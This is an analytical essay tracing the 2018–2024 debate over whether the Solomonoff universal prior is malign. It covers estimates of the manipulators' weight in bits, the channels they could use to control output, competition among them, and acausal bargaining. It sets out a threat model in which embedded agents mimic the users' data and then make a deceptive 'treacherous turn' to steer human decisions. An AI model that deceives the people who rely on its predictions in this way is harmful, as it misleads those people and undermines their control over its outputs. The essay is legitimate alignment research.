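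The two rules look alike because in both, someone else's act depends on the agent's choice, but the reasons for the dependence differ. Bo gives because he expects Ann's gift. If he had no interest in it, his conduct would no longer depend on hers, p₁ would equal p₀, and the reciprocity term would be zero. The users act because they trust a forecast, and they would act the same way if the manipulators had nothing to offer them, so the manipulators' rule has no reciprocity term. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, writes of "acausal attacks", and "attack" fits this structure better than "trade" does.

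### Three links between a choice and a forecast

A commenter was puzzled that an agent could control something by predicting it. The universal prior makes this more puzzling because it is a mathematical object, fixed once someone has chosen the universal machine U, so it seems that nobody could influence it. Whether the manipulators can influence a forecast depends on which of three possible links connects their choice to it.

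The simplest is causal. If a device with unlimited computing power actually ran every program, the manipulators' universe would be a process inside it. By writing a bit on the output channel, they would change the device's later states and eventually its forecast, and so influence its users. Even a follower of CDT could see a reason to do this if she believed she was inside such a device and cared about what happened outside it. However, no ordinary computer could be such a device.

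The second link is logical, and it holds even if nobody runs the programs. Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and computes a world in which a woman called Eve decides what to print next. The other is 11 bits long and prints 0. The probability of a 1 is then two thirds if Eve decides on 1 and zero if she decides on 0.

If Eve decides on 1, this probability is two thirds because of her decision, since her deliberation is part of the calculation that defines it. She can't change the probability, which was two thirds all along, just as 6,288 and 1,048 always added up to 7,336. Someone can influence a mathematical object in the sense that their decision helps determine what it is.

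Eve's program is deterministic and can print only one thing, but it still makes sense to ask what the probability would have been if she had printed the other. Every agent in a deterministic world is in the same position and has to compare its options before it knows which one it will choose. The difficulty is how to say what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, and decision theorists have no agreed answer. Eve's influence on the prior can give her a reason to print 1 under EDT or UDT, but not under CDT, because that influence isn't causal.

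The manipulators' choice is part of many such calculations at once. Christiano pointed out that they live in infinitely many programs, which compute the same universe but read it through different output channels. They want the programs that print the users' data followed by a 1 to have more total weight than those that print the same data followed by a 0, and they don't need to know which program is "really" theirs to pursue this.

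Christiano was mainly thinking of systems that can't calculate the universal prior and reason about it abstractly instead. Such a system infers what the manipulators would do without running their civilisation, and its forecast depends on that inference. The third link therefore holds only to the extent that the inference depends on what the civilisation chooses. If the system concludes from general considerations that civilisations of a certain kind would print 1, and would have concluded this whatever one particular civilisation chose, then the forecast shifts but that civilisation's choice made no difference to it. Ann had the same problem with a Bo who gives nine times out of ten whatever she does.

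So part of the modelling problem returns on the users' side, because the system they rely on now has to model the manipulators. Christiano wrote that if the manipulators can't influence the users' beliefs about them, their project never gets started. They might influence those beliefs by adopting their policy early and being predictable. The users might also simulate a civilisation's early history to check whether its members commit to influencing the prior. Someone inside such a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to commit, because the users will see it and adjust their forecast. Christiano thought this was in some sense the most robust version of his argument. It doesn't require anyone to reject CDT, though the users must run the right simulations.

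A comment under the forum post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the converse problem. The argument is about the actual universal prior, so if the manipulators are trying to influence a computable substitute, someone has to show that doing so also influences the prior itself.

### Why would they bother?

If no device runs the manipulators, they need two attitudes that many agents may lack. They have to care about what happens in other universes, and they have to treat logical effects as reasons to act, unless a simulation of their early history gives them a causal reason. Ann needed much the same attitudes to trade.

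A civilisation with ordinary goals could care about other universes. If it values the flourishing of people like its own members, it may value that flourishing wherever they live, and influence over the prior might produce more of it elsewhere. But the return may be small. One commenter called it a "measly influence over our beliefs", given how many others would be competing for it. A civilisation could instead spend the same resources on flourishing at home, so influencing the prior would be worthwhile only if it took very few resources or the distant decision was very important.

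Another critic argued that the treacherous turn would be suicidal. If the manipulators think that they exist only because someone outside is running their program, and that the run ends when the program makes a mistake, they have a strong reason to keep predicting accurately. A faction that wanted to stay alive would have more support than one that wanted to risk everything on a single lie. The objection makes sense if the link is causal and the users shut down programs that fail. It has little force if the link is logical, because the universe that a program describes doesn't end when a predictor stops giving the program weight.

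Civilisations that don't care about the prior do little to stop those that do. They don't try to match anyone's sensor data, so the output on their channels soon differs from the data and the predictor discards it. The manipulators' rarity therefore only reduces their starting weight. Christiano thought one in a million was a surprisingly low estimate of the share of civilisations that would try, though not indefensible. But he wrote that the argument fails if no civilisation reasons in the required way.

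In the same discussion, he said he was fairly confident that a civilisation that tried would find simpler output channels than a camera on Earth. His main uncertainty was "whether any sophisticated civilizations are motivated to do this kind of thing". He added that the answer may depend on the predictor and how much reasoning it has time to do. A civilisation has no such reason to influence a predictor that stops before working out what the civilisation would choose.

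## 2018 to 2021: what the manipulators must know about the predictor

Only the manipulators need to model the other side. An ideal Solomonoff predictor has no model of who lives inside its programs, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* observes that it doesn't even expect to be running on a computer.

The manipulators must know which sequence the users will feed to the predictor, which decision depends on the next bit, which version of the prior the users have adopted, and which output channel will carry the message. They can't simulate the users exactly because the prior is uncomputable, as *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out. Much of the debate between 2018 and 2021 was about how much the manipulators' ignorance hinders them.

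One can measure the manipulators' loss from this ignorance in bits. If they have to guess at something and are right in one program out of 1,024, they keep 1/1,024 of their weight, a loss of 10 bits. Whether that matters depends on how much more weight they had than their rivals to begin with, and on how many bits their rivals lose.

### A reasoner inside the program

In 2018 Vladimir Mikulik restated the argument in Christiano's post as a comparison between two programs that print the same string. One is the intended program, and the other contains a reasoner who decides to print the string. Mikulik assumes that for some strings the program with the reasoner is shorter, in which case it contributes most of the string's weight.

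Let S be the sequence the camera produces, and let S′ agree with S up to the decisive bit and then differ. Nothing in our physics produces S′, so the shortest natural program for it may be very long. A program that contains a reasoner and its goals could therefore be shorter. The prior doesn't penalise running time, so the reasoner could examine nearly every possible civilisation before choosing whose decisions to influence.

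Mikulik distinguished the claim that reasoners add some weight to S′ from Christiano's stronger claim that S′ ends up with about as much weight as S. He found the weaker claim worrying enough, but it doesn't threaten the users by itself. If S′ moves from 100 bits behind S to 40 bits behind, the forecast is practically unchanged. Mikulik also granted that some reasoners would promote S itself, and he couldn't say which side would have more weight.

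A commenter doubted that S′ could be nearly as short as S, because the program has to specify both a deceiver and the sequence it is targeting, which seems to take as many bits as S does. The reply was that the program needs to specify neither, since its laws produce the agents and the agents choose a target at random. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, choosing at random among those strings saves about 50 bits.

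The commenter accepted that this greatly shortened the description needed to specify an agent, but then raised a better objection. If predicting S is so useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should provide a short way to specify S without any agents. On this view, the manipulators gain no advantage from knowing what matters, because a shorter program without agents could contain the same knowledge.

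The defender answered that a camera which a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, just more important. A program without agents would have to define importance. It would have to pick out sequences whose prediction matters a great deal to people who use a certain version of the prior, and identify that version as whichever one those people had adopted. Manipulators need no such definition in their program, because they find out what is important by studying other worlds. The defender agreed, however, that the argument depends on how many bits each route takes.

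### Sixteen bytes and a million

Mark Xu estimated some of these constants in 2020, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He started with the Game of Life, which programmers competing to write the shortest code have written in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu took the smallest figure because manipulators can concentrate on users whose version of the prior gives the manipulators' universe a short description. He guessed that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would fit in an eight-by-eight block of cells, or 8 bytes, and that a rule for reading one cell at long intervals would take 2 bytes. He widened the total of 16 bytes to a range of 10 to 1,000.

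He compared this with the users' observations, which contain at least a million bytes of information. They show that the users are using the prior, are making an important decision and have chosen a particular universal machine. He argued that any program that is still a candidate after such observations must be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe with agents would then take up a tiny part of the program, and the rest could specify details that make that universe's inhabitants want to influence this decision.

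This comparison is weak, because a short program can print a very long string. A million bytes of observations rule out short programs only if nothing can compress them. The intended program is supposed to compress them heavily, into simple physics plus the location of a camera. Xu acknowledged that the estimate might have the reasoning backwards. The manipulators and their honest rivals also have to reproduce the same million bytes, so the amount of data gives neither an advantage.

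Xu's estimate of the anthropic update is more useful because it concerns an advantage that the intended program lacks. He guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given group of manipulators, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. By ignoring all other cases, the manipulators can give the ones they care about between a billion and a trillion times as much predictive weight, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

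That would settle a close comparison, but Xu's estimate for the universe itself ranges from 80 to 8,000 bits. He replied, in effect, that the relevant figure is the low end, since the argument needs only one universe of willing manipulators that is simple compared with other programs of equal predictive power. The program still needs bits to pick out a universe whose inhabitants are willing, and Xu gave no figure for that.

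### An output nobody inside can see

Michael Cohen, a critic of Christiano's argument, made the fullest case in 2021 that the manipulators can't know enough about the predictor. He starts by noting that a universal machine can keep its calculations on work tapes and print its results on a separate output tape, which it writes on but never reads. The manipulators' universe is on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects it, so no experiment of theirs could detect what the machine has printed or which events in their world made it print.

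Cohen illustrated how many possibilities this leaves with a small machine that has one input tape, two work tapes, two symbols and ten internal states. It can be in 80 situations, since the three tape heads can read eight combinations of symbols in each state. In each situation, the machine may print a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3^80 printing rules, or about 10^38, all compatible with the same universe, and guessing the right one would take about 127 bits. Even if the inhabitants discovered that state 7 is responsible for most of their physics, they would not know whether the machine prints anything in that state, so they have no reason to expect a beacon that is conspicuous in their world to appear in the output.

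The manipulators know that they exist. If they also assume that someone is running their universe for its predictions, they can infer that its output has so far matched some stream of data from a world that contains computers, but not which part of their world produced the match.

Cohen also expected control to be difficult. He argued that the output is unlikely to come from a simple spot in the manipulators' universe, because a much simpler program could print the same bits without computing a civilisation. If their program has a lot of weight, its output probably depends on the most complex features of their society, and the other inhabitants won't let a few enthusiasts rearrange those. Cohen imagined trying it himself. If he wanted whoever was watching to believe that virtue is rewarded, the best he could do would be to reward the virtuous people around him.

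Cohen's last objection was that Christiano's manipulators don't behave like rational agents. A rational agent who can choose between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 1 or nothing takes the 0.9. She doesn't toss a coin and then act as if the result told her the gamble will pay 1. Cohen thought the manipulators do the same thing as the coin tosser when they pick a channel at random and then act as if they knew it was the right one. Christiano could always reply that a few bits are enough to select the histories in which they act this way. But Cohen argued that, by the end, so many small interventions have overridden the manipulators' judgement that their pursuit of goals explains little of what they do.

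### What a wrong guess does

Christiano agreed that the manipulators can't know the channel, but he denied that this prevents them from aiming. The disagreement is clearest in a case that Cohen put to him. For every rule that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple rule prints a 0 instead. So if the manipulators care only about whether the next bit is a 1, it seems that no action is better than any other.

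But the manipulators write the whole sequence, including the part the users have already seen. Suppose the users' data are 0100 and the manipulators want the next bit to be a 1. They write 01001. A channel that reverses every bit turns this into 10110, which is wrong from the first bit, so the predictor discards that program. The channels that reproduce the message correctly print a 1 next. Not knowing which kind of channel they have halves the manipulators' weight, a loss of one bit, but it doesn't push the forecast towards 0. A rule that reads a camera might reverse the bits too, so the intended program's weight is also halved.

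The lack of feedback matters less for the same reason. Feedback would let the manipulators abandon failed attempts, but the predictor already removes those when it compares each program with the data, and the manipulators don't need to know which attempts are left. Ann is in a worse position, because if the chance that she has understood Bo correctly falls by a factor of a thousand, so does her expected return. Manipulators with a large enough lead can take the same loss and stay ahead, just as they could when acting only some of the time.

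None of Cohen's 3^80 rules reads a camera either, so they leave out the kind of rule in dispute. In the Game of Life, a recording on a hard drive would be a scattered pattern of cells moving across the grid, and a machine would need many extra states to follow it. Christiano therefore compared rules that add such states. He supposed that a fraction 2^(−1000) of them read a particular camera, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. Manipulators who control those events would then have a 400-bit advantage over the camera, even though they fail on almost every rule. Cohen accepted that some of these longer rules are simpler than others.

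The 400 bits are invented, but the form of the comparison seems right. The manipulators' chance of finding the channel can be extremely small so long as the camera's chance of being the channel is smaller. They can also improve their chances by writing the message in many places, or by holding it in a single cell for many consecutive steps. Christiano expected them to have an overwhelming advantage if they devote a larger share of their universe and its history to this work than the users devote to cameras. He called this conclusion tentative, and granted that a camera on Earth has the advantage of coming earlier in history, in a world where less is going on. A rule such as "find something interesting and read it" would lead to the camera more easily than to a message from a civilisation billions of years old.

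The manipulators also need a channel that starts late. A commenter on Mikulik's post had worried that specifying the starting time alone would take a huge number of bits, but Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. And a channel that waits for a short trigger pattern at a fixed place doesn't need a starting time. The intended program needs a similar number of extra bits, since its camera didn't exist at the beginning of the universe either.

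Cohen had described the manipulators as completely ignorant of their output, but during this exchange he granted that they know one thing about it, that it is simple relative to their universe. If they write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere, that string becomes slightly more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this gave them extremely limited control.

### 96 bits against 30

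The manipulators' advantage over a camera may be the wrong thing to measure because, as Cohen pointed out, they too have to find the users' camera among all the sequences they might want to print. He proposed comparing them instead with a program that makes the anthropic update directly. This program would search possible universes for sequences on which important decisions depend and print one, chosen with probability proportional to its weight in the universal prior. Nobody in it would choose the output in order to deceive, so it would never make the treacherous turn.

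In the earlier example with 2^20 important sensors, choosing the right one cost the manipulators 20 bits. The direct program has to choose among the same sensors and pays the same 20 bits, so the cost of singling out the users' camera cancels. What remains is the number of bits each side needs before it starts choosing. Cohen gave these estimates:

| What the program has to provide | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
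|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine hasn't yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to print important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make the treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Manipulators, total** | **96** | |
| **Program that makes the anthropic update directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

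The 66-bit gap means odds of about 74 billion billion to one (2^66) against the manipulators. When Christiano asked what the third row meant, Cohen lowered it from 40 bits to 25. That reduces the manipulators' total to 81 bits and the gap to 51, still leaving odds of more than two million billion to one against them. On either estimate, the manipulators have no noticeable effect on the forecast.

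These ranges are guesses, each intended to have an even chance of containing the estimate Cohen would reach after an hour's thought. The manipulators need 47 bits and the direct program needs 18 if every figure is at the bottom of its range, or 277 and 100 if every figure is at the top. The manipulators lose in both cases, and Cohen said the ranges were fairly correlated, which makes these cases more relevant than a mixture of high and low figures. But with low figures for the manipulators and a high one for the direct program, the manipulators would win by 53 bits.

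Xu's 16 bytes (128 bits) exceed Cohen's total for the manipulators, even though Xu was defending the argument and Cohen was attacking it. They had different machines in mind, and Cohen's table leaves out some basic bits that he thought both programs need. The forecast is affected only by the difference in length between two programs on the same machine, and Xu did not estimate the length of a direct program.

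### The easiest pattern to engineer

Christiano objected that the first three rows penalise the manipulators for a particular universe, a late start and a lucky guess about the channel, while the direct program can search all possible worlds. A fair comparison, he said, would let both programs search, one for important decisions and the other for some pattern that a civilisation could engineer if it were trying to influence the prior. The manipulators can choose whichever pattern is easiest to specify. Christiano found it hard to think of any search for important decisions that didn't have an obviously simpler counterpart that searched for an engineered pattern.

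Cohen agreed that searching would save the manipulators a significant number of bits, but he did not think this settled the matter. Such a program has to find patterns that somebody did engineer. If it finds several, it has to combine them or decide which takes precedence, and then it has to turn a physical structure into a string of bits. He also warned that a more specific target doesn't always take longer to describe. "Find a prime number" is probably a shorter instruction than "find a number with fewer than six factors", although every prime has fewer than six. He first guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, without saying which was shorter.

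That leaves the 20 bits in the table's last two motive rows, which correspond to one civilisation in a million, a fraction Christiano found surprisingly low. He saw no reason to separate the decision to control output from the decision to risk a lie, since a civilisation that wanted to influence predictors would presumably do both. Cohen had separated them because he thought most civilisations that tried to control their output would do so to survive. His 5 bits for the second decision mean that only one in 32 of these civilisations would ever risk a lie.

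Christiano also pointed out that the search might make most of the 15 bits unnecessary. If the program looks for a pattern that hardly ever occurs unless someone is trying to influence a predictor, whatever it finds will usually come from a civilisation that has already decided to try. Suppose this search takes 15 bits less than Cohen's 30 for the direct program, the most that his guess allows. With all 20 bits for motive added, the manipulators need 35 bits, 5 more than the direct program, and have about 3 per cent of the forecast. Without the 15 bits, they need only 20 and have 99.9 per cent. But if the search takes 15 bits more than the direct program, they need 50 even with that saving, and have about a millionth of the forecast.

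Cohen's huge odds depend on requiring the manipulators' program to specify one universe and one guess. If the program may search instead, the odds are smaller and much less certain. Christiano called the comparison a "blow-out" in the manipulators' favour, but he gave no estimates of his own to compare with those in the table. His case for the shorter search is plausible, because a civilisation with billions of years can look for the pattern that is easiest to describe. But nobody in the exchange even outlined either search program, and the outcome depends on a difference of perhaps 15 bits between them.

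The motive rows also depend on the other rows. A civilisation that expected to be 66 bits behind would gain almost nothing by trying, so few would try, and one in a million might be too high. If the manipulators expect a large lead, the same effort would gain them a great deal of influence, and more of them should want to try. Christiano said that the figure would depend on how many resources the influence required.

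### What ignorance still costs

Manipulators can spread their attempts over all the predictions they want to influence, and Christiano put the resulting loss, in bits, at the logarithm of the number of those predictions. Narrowing the list doesn't help them as a group. If one civilisation concentrates on a hundredth of the users, it gains about 7 bits with each of them, but any particular user has a 99 per cent chance of not being targeted. If many civilisations choose different hundredths, only 1 per cent of the civilisations target any given user, which cancels the 7-bit gain.

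The manipulators gain more from knowing which version of the prior the users have adopted. Xu estimates that this knowledge accounts for 20 to 30 bits of the anthropic update, and suggests that the users could try to withhold it by letting very precise historical data determine their universal machine. Manipulators who couldn't reconstruct that history wouldn't know which users favoured their universe, so they would lose the advantage of concentrating on those users. This defence fails against any civilisation that can run an exact simulation, and Xu adds that groups in different universes might coordinate to get around it.

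The sequence is the hardest thing to know. To predict a sensor on Earth, the manipulators may have to compute the history that led up to it, and they may decide that the influence isn't worth so much computing power. Xu answers that one calculation can serve many attempts, and that some universes will have far more computing power than others. The manipulators can use a fast channel even if the calculation is slow, because they can finish it first and broadcast the results later. If their physics doesn't let them change a cell at every time step, they have to use a slower channel and accept whatever extra bits that requires.

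Computing power doesn't help if a small error about the past spoils the prediction. In one exchange, a defender of the argument conceded that getting history exactly right might be the manipulators' greatest difficulty, and that it could make the actual universal prior harmless once someone conditions it on real data. But a practical system that only reasons about the prior can't check the details of a simulated history any better than the manipulators can, so a good approximation might be enough to deceive it.

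The manipulators therefore need a perfect model of the ideal predictor's data. An imperfect model may be enough for a practical system, but then the users' side of the modelling problem returns.

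## 2018 to 2021: competition among manipulators

Manipulators don't have to bargain with the users of a Solomonoff predictor, but they may have to bargain with one another. Suppose one civilisation wants the machine in the sealed-room case built and another wants to prevent it. Both copy the sensor data correctly, so both still have weight at the decisive bit, where one prints 1 and the other prints 0.

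Critics of Christiano's argument hoped that conflicts among manipulators would make them harmless. Some replies to these critics rely on acausal trade between universes, so they face the objections that the original argument avoided by requiring nothing of the users.

### Do opposed efforts cancel?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* states the objection that civilisations in different universes are unlikely to share preferences, so on average as many should push a decision one way as the other. It adds that the civilisations can work this out themselves, so they will expect almost no influence and won't try. If a few try anyway, their efforts should cancel out.

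But a group can make a difference even when the efforts balance overall. Suppose there are 100 groups that each weigh as much as the intended program, which prints 0. Fifty groups print 1 and fifty print 0, so the probability of a 1 is 50/101, or about 49.5 per cent. If one of the groups printing 1 drops out, the probability falls to 49 per cent. That group was shifting the forecast by about half a percentage point, which is worth doing if what it stands to gain is worth more than about 200 times the resources it uses. The groups printing 0 have a similar reason to continue.

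The objection also assumes that a decision has only two options. Xu's own example of a decision worth manipulating is which program the users should write and run next, since a civilisation could use it to write itself into their universe. Each of 100 groups would print a different program. If the users ran a program drawn at random from the forecast, each group's program would run about once in 100 times. The groups would divide the influence among themselves, leaving very little for the intended program. They might even agree on an earlier yes-or-no decision, such as whether to run a program chosen by the predictor.

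### One simple universe

Xu replied that a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, because weight halves with every extra bit. If the simplest universe with willing manipulators is 10 bits shorter than each of its rivals, it takes 1,024 rivals to match its weight. Manipulators in those rivals who chose sides at random would also mostly cancel one another out, with about 512 universes, give or take 16, favouring each answer. If the intended program's weight is negligible, the simplest universe's manipulators would then determine which answer is favoured, giving it about 75 per cent of the forecast.

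Xu did not show that one universe dominates. The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit, so if willing civilisations become more numerous at the same rate, longer programs together have as much weight as shorter ones. One set of physical laws can also produce many histories, as Christiano's argument assumes. Civilisations in different histories of the simplest universe could have similar weight, opposite goals and no way to communicate. But they would share their physics and perhaps a long past, so their decisions might correlate more closely than those of unrelated civilisations.

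A dominant civilisation might also extend its lead. Xu considered manipulators who take over a universe and influence the prior from there, which helps them take over more universes. He thought this effect might be strong or negligible. The length penalty limits it. If the manipulators captured a thousand universes, each with a description 20 bits longer than that of their own universe, their weight would increase by only about a tenth of one per cent.

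One commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* expected conflict inside a single universe, an "intergalactic war over what string to output". The commenter argued that intelligent beings identify with whatever distinguishes them from their neighbours, and that their values mostly set them against those neighbours. A short program can't contain any of these traits, so the most its inhabitants could do is get some form of life from their universe into ours, as if humans spent a billion years tricking God into re-creating slime moulds after humanity was gone.

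The reply was that exponential decay (the halving of weight with each bit) and acausal trade make such a war unlikely. Neither helps much here, because these factions live in the same universe. The length penalty only distinguishes between universes with programs of different lengths, and the factions can negotiate, sign treaties and inspect each other's equipment without acausal trade. They may still fail to agree, but not because of the usual objections to acausal trade.

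### Different targets

Different civilisations may also care about different decisions. Xu suggested that very few universes are both simple enough to have much influence and home to civilisations interested in any particular decision. A later reviewer of his post pointed out that nobody had counted how many universes with willing manipulators the short programs compute, or how many users of the prior they could influence. The reviewer added that the manipulators and users might even be in the same universes, since manipulating the prior and using it both require huge computations. Without these counts, nobody can say whether a typical decision attracts no manipulators, one, or thousands.

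If the different decisions depend on the same sequence, disagreement can protect the users. For example, 100 groups, each with the same weight as the intended program, might all copy one sensor but care about different bits. Each group has to print every earlier bit correctly to reach its own. At the first decision, one group lies and the other 99 print the truth, so the lie has a probability of less than 1 per cent. Lies at later decisions are also improbable until few groups are left.

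Cooperation would make these manipulators more dangerous. They could pool their weight and have half of the remaining weight predict a false answer at each decision they attacked. The false answer would then get more than 40 per cent of the forecast at each of the first five attacks. After those five, the pool would have shrunk from 100 times the intended program's weight to about three times, so the groups would have to agree in advance, without communicating, on which few of their 100 decisions to attack.

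### A lottery with 100 players

Xu also considered a less favourable case for the manipulators, in which 100 universes with equal influence and different preferences seek to influence every decision. Each could act with a probability of 1 per cent. Xu wrote that each would then get, in expectation, a hundredth of the resources at stake, which might be a good deal if the resources were vast.

Some invented figures illustrate the benefit. Suppose each of 100 universes outweighs the intended program by a very large factor, and each loses 1 unit by acting and gains 50 by winning. If all 100 act, each has a 1 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 units, so each expects a net loss of 0.5. Under the lottery, each acts with a probability of 1 per cent, and the probability that at least one acts is about 63 per cent. Each universe therefore wins about 0.63 per cent of the time, which is worth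 0.32 units, and loses an average of only 0.01 by acting, so it expects a net gain of about 0.31.

Separate draws are somewhat wasteful, because in 37 per cent of cases nobody acts, and in another 26 per cent at least two universes do. The universes could avoid this by all using the same two digits of π to pick the winner. Each would then expect 0.49 units. But they would all need the same numbered list of players, whereas in Xu's version each universe only has to know roughly how many rivals it has.

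The way a universe makes its draw also matters. If extra bits in the program determine chance events, every outcome of the draw occurs in some program. Each universe therefore always acts with one per cent of its weight, and no single universe wins. All 100 universes still compete, with the same shares as before, but use a hundredth of the resources. The lottery then saves resources in the same way as Christiano's earlier proposal for a single civilisation, and it likewise works only if the manipulators' combined lead over the intended program is large.

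In the original version, a universe that cheats by always acting while the other 99 keep to the lottery wins 63 per cent of the time and expects a net gain of almost 31 units, about 100 times what it gets by complying. Xu answered that the players would not defect against each other, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory, the theory under which the twins cooperate. So the lottery does depend on acausal cooperation, because a universe has reason to hold back only if its restraint makes the others' restraint sufficiently more likely, as with Ann and Bo.

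Xu's example makes this cooperation as easy as possible because all 100 players are in the same position. Oesterheld's point about Dennis applies well, since a player that makes an exception for itself has evidence that the others will too. It applies much less well if one player's universe has a program 10 bits shorter than the rest. That player would win about 91 per cent of the time if everybody acted, so it would be unlikely to accept 1 per cent.

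### What a bargain could gain

Xu mentioned acausal trade as a more exotic solution, in which different universes form collectives that push decisions in an agreed direction. Christiano's 2021 story includes something similar. If our descendants found that manipulators had a large structural advantage over cameras, they would realise that their main competitors were other manipulators. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that they would then make bargains early in their history to avoid wasting resources, and would spend just enough to ensure that manipulators collectively dominated the prediction.

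Manipulators could also gain from exchanging services. Suppose civilisation A has a short program on the universal machine that northern users have adopted, while civilisation B has a short one on the southern users' machine. A cares mainly about a decision in the south, and B about one in the north. Each has little influence over the decision it cares about, but can easily influence the other's. A larger coalition could agree, before anyone knew which machine the users would pick, that whichever member had a short program on that machine would serve them all. That would weaken the defence of choosing the machine at random.

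These are full acausal trades, so A has the same problem modelling B that Ann had modelling Bo. The manipulators in Christiano's story have an advantage over Ann because they have already studied the whole population of civilisations.

Civilisations that know the population still have to decide how to weigh its members' goals. One that knows it is strong will want strength to count, while a weak one will prefer equal shares. Committing to a bargain early may help, because civilisations that don't yet know how simple their own universes are have similar reasons to insure against being weak. But they can't agree on what counts as early, and a civilisation that has already discovered its strength would have less reason to join. In 2018, a defender of Christiano's argument said he expected manipulators to agree to use their influence for compromise values, but admitted that this was a minority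 view.

### When crowding stops

That remark came in an exchange under *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*, a post by the forum writer X4vier. The index page *malign prior arguments* dates the post to June 2018. The critic in the exchange was the commenter who had called the manipulators' influence over our beliefs "measly" because so many others with opposing values would be competing for it.

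The defender replied that if the prior is benign, few manipulators are competing, so anyone who tries gets a lot of influence. If it is malign, he said, the critic has already conceded the point. He accepted that crowding sets a limit, since returns fall as more manipulators join. But he thought Christiano's argument implied that manipulators would keep entering at least until they held a large majority of the weight, and the critic agreed.

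A small model, with invented figures, illustrates how this works and what it assumes. Let every rival have a weight of 1, and let the intended program have a weight of w. Each rival wants a different outcome and gets it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If n rivals enter, that share is 1/(n + w), so rivals keep entering until

stake / (n + w) = cost.

With a stake 100 times the cost, n + w comes to 100.

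| Weight of the intended program | Rivals who enter | Rivals' share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0% |

When the intended program weighs no more than a single rival, the defender is right, and crowding stops only when manipulators have almost the whole forecast. In the last row, however, the intended program is so heavy that the prior is benign and a newcomer would still get almost nothing. The defender's dilemma leaves out this case because the defender assumes that a lone civilisation would have a lot of influence, which Cohen disputed with his estimates in bits. At Cohen's original gap of 66 bits, nobody in this model would enter unless the stake were more than 74 billion billion times the cost. The equilibrium argument therefore answers the worry about competition but gives no further reason to think that manipulators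 outweigh the intended program.

The model also assumes that rivals know how many others will enter, although they can't observe one another. They could work this out from a rough estimate of how many civilisations are able to enter. If a million are able to, each can enter with a probability of about one in 10,000, so that about 100 do. None has to simulate a particular rival that is simulating it in turn, so there is no regress.

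### Wasted effort and false forecasts

In the top row of the table, each of the 99 rivals breaks even. Together they expect to win 99 units and spend 99. Competition has used up the entire gain, as the critic expected, but the intended program still has only 1 per cent of the forecast.

If the rivals could agree on a compromise goal worth 100 units to them in total, they would do best to send only nine manipulators. Those nine would have 90 per cent of the forecast, worth 90 units, and sending them would use up 9 units, leaving 81 to share. In this model, then, failing to agree raises the manipulators' share from 90 to 99 per cent and makes the users' forecast less accurate.

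Foreseeing this waste would keep all the manipulators out only if they had some way to hold each other to staying out, such as the kind of correlation that makes twins cooperate. If nobody else enters, a single rival gets half of the forecast, worth 50 units, in exchange for 1, so each has a strong reason to enter if it expects the others to stay away. The claim that manipulators will see the futility of competing and give up therefore requires more cooperation between them than the claim that they will manipulate.

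The forecast is also wrong when manipulators compete over a single yes-or-no bit. If they outweigh the intended program by 1,000 to 1 and split evenly between 0 and 1, the forecast puts the probability of a 1 at almost exactly 50 per cent, even though the intended program prints 0, as the woman in the sealed room would. Users who build the machine with a probability equal to the forecast will build it half the time, against her advice. Users who build it only if the forecast is above 90 per cent will not build it and will avoid the harm, but they will have learned nothing about what she would say.

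Manipulators can ruin a forecast in this way without cooperating, provided that they outweigh the intended program and care about the same decision. A civilisation also needs no allies if its lead over both the intended program and its rivals is large enough. Equal rivals need to cooperate to move a decision in a direction they all accept, or to stop wasting resources on each other.

Whether the manipulators cooperate could also affect what the users end up with. Xu discusses a desperate last resort, suggested by Christiano, in which humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that will control the entire future. Manipulators would care greatly about that decision, and the result would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. Xu added that the result might include some fraction of human values if acausal trade and "value handshakes",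 in which agents merge their goals into a compromise, both work. However, a commenter on the post noted that the prior gives a program no extra weight for containing agents who are willing to trade. A civilisation that could win alone would also have no need to leave humans a share.

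## 2018 to 2024: whether the reasoning runs in a circle

Manipulators decide what to print by working out what a forecast will lead the users to do, but the forecast depends on what the manipulators print. Ann and Bo faced a similar loop when each tried to simulate the other. If the manipulators' reasoning can't get started for the same reason, it doesn't matter how much weight they have.

### Two loops

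In a trade, the loop runs through two minds:

Ann's choice → Bo's forecast of it → Bo's choice → Ann's forecast of it → Ann's choice

Manipulation has only two steps:

the manipulators' output → the forecast → what the users do

The manipulators have to predict the effects along both arrows before they choose, but the first arrow requires only arithmetic. Let W be the total weight of the programs that still fit the data, and w the manipulators' part of it. If they switch from printing 0 to printing 1, the probability of a 1 rises by w/W, whatever the other programs print. Ann, by contrast, has to understand Bo to know whether he would respond to her gift by giving more, giving less or not giving at all.

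So manipulators who want the machine built don't need to calculate a forecast to know that they should print 1. They need W only to judge whether the effect is large enough to justify the work, and a rough estimate will often suffice.

The circularity can also arise through the data. The woman in the sealed room never sees a forecast, so her bits don't depend on the predictor. But a sensor in a room full of people who act on yesterday's forecasts records the effects of those forecasts, and the manipulators have to reproduce them. This is easier if the past forecasts were nearly certain and correct, because anyone who knows the bits then also knows the forecasts.

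### A prior that no program can run

In August 2024 a critic, who had tried to state the problem in 2018, argued that the usual accounts describe something impossible. In those accounts, the manipulators search other universes for people who use the universal prior. But the prior is uncomputable, so no program can simulate a universe where people use it. People in a computable universe can only use a procedure that resembles the prior, and although the manipulators can study that procedure, it is not the prior the argument is about.

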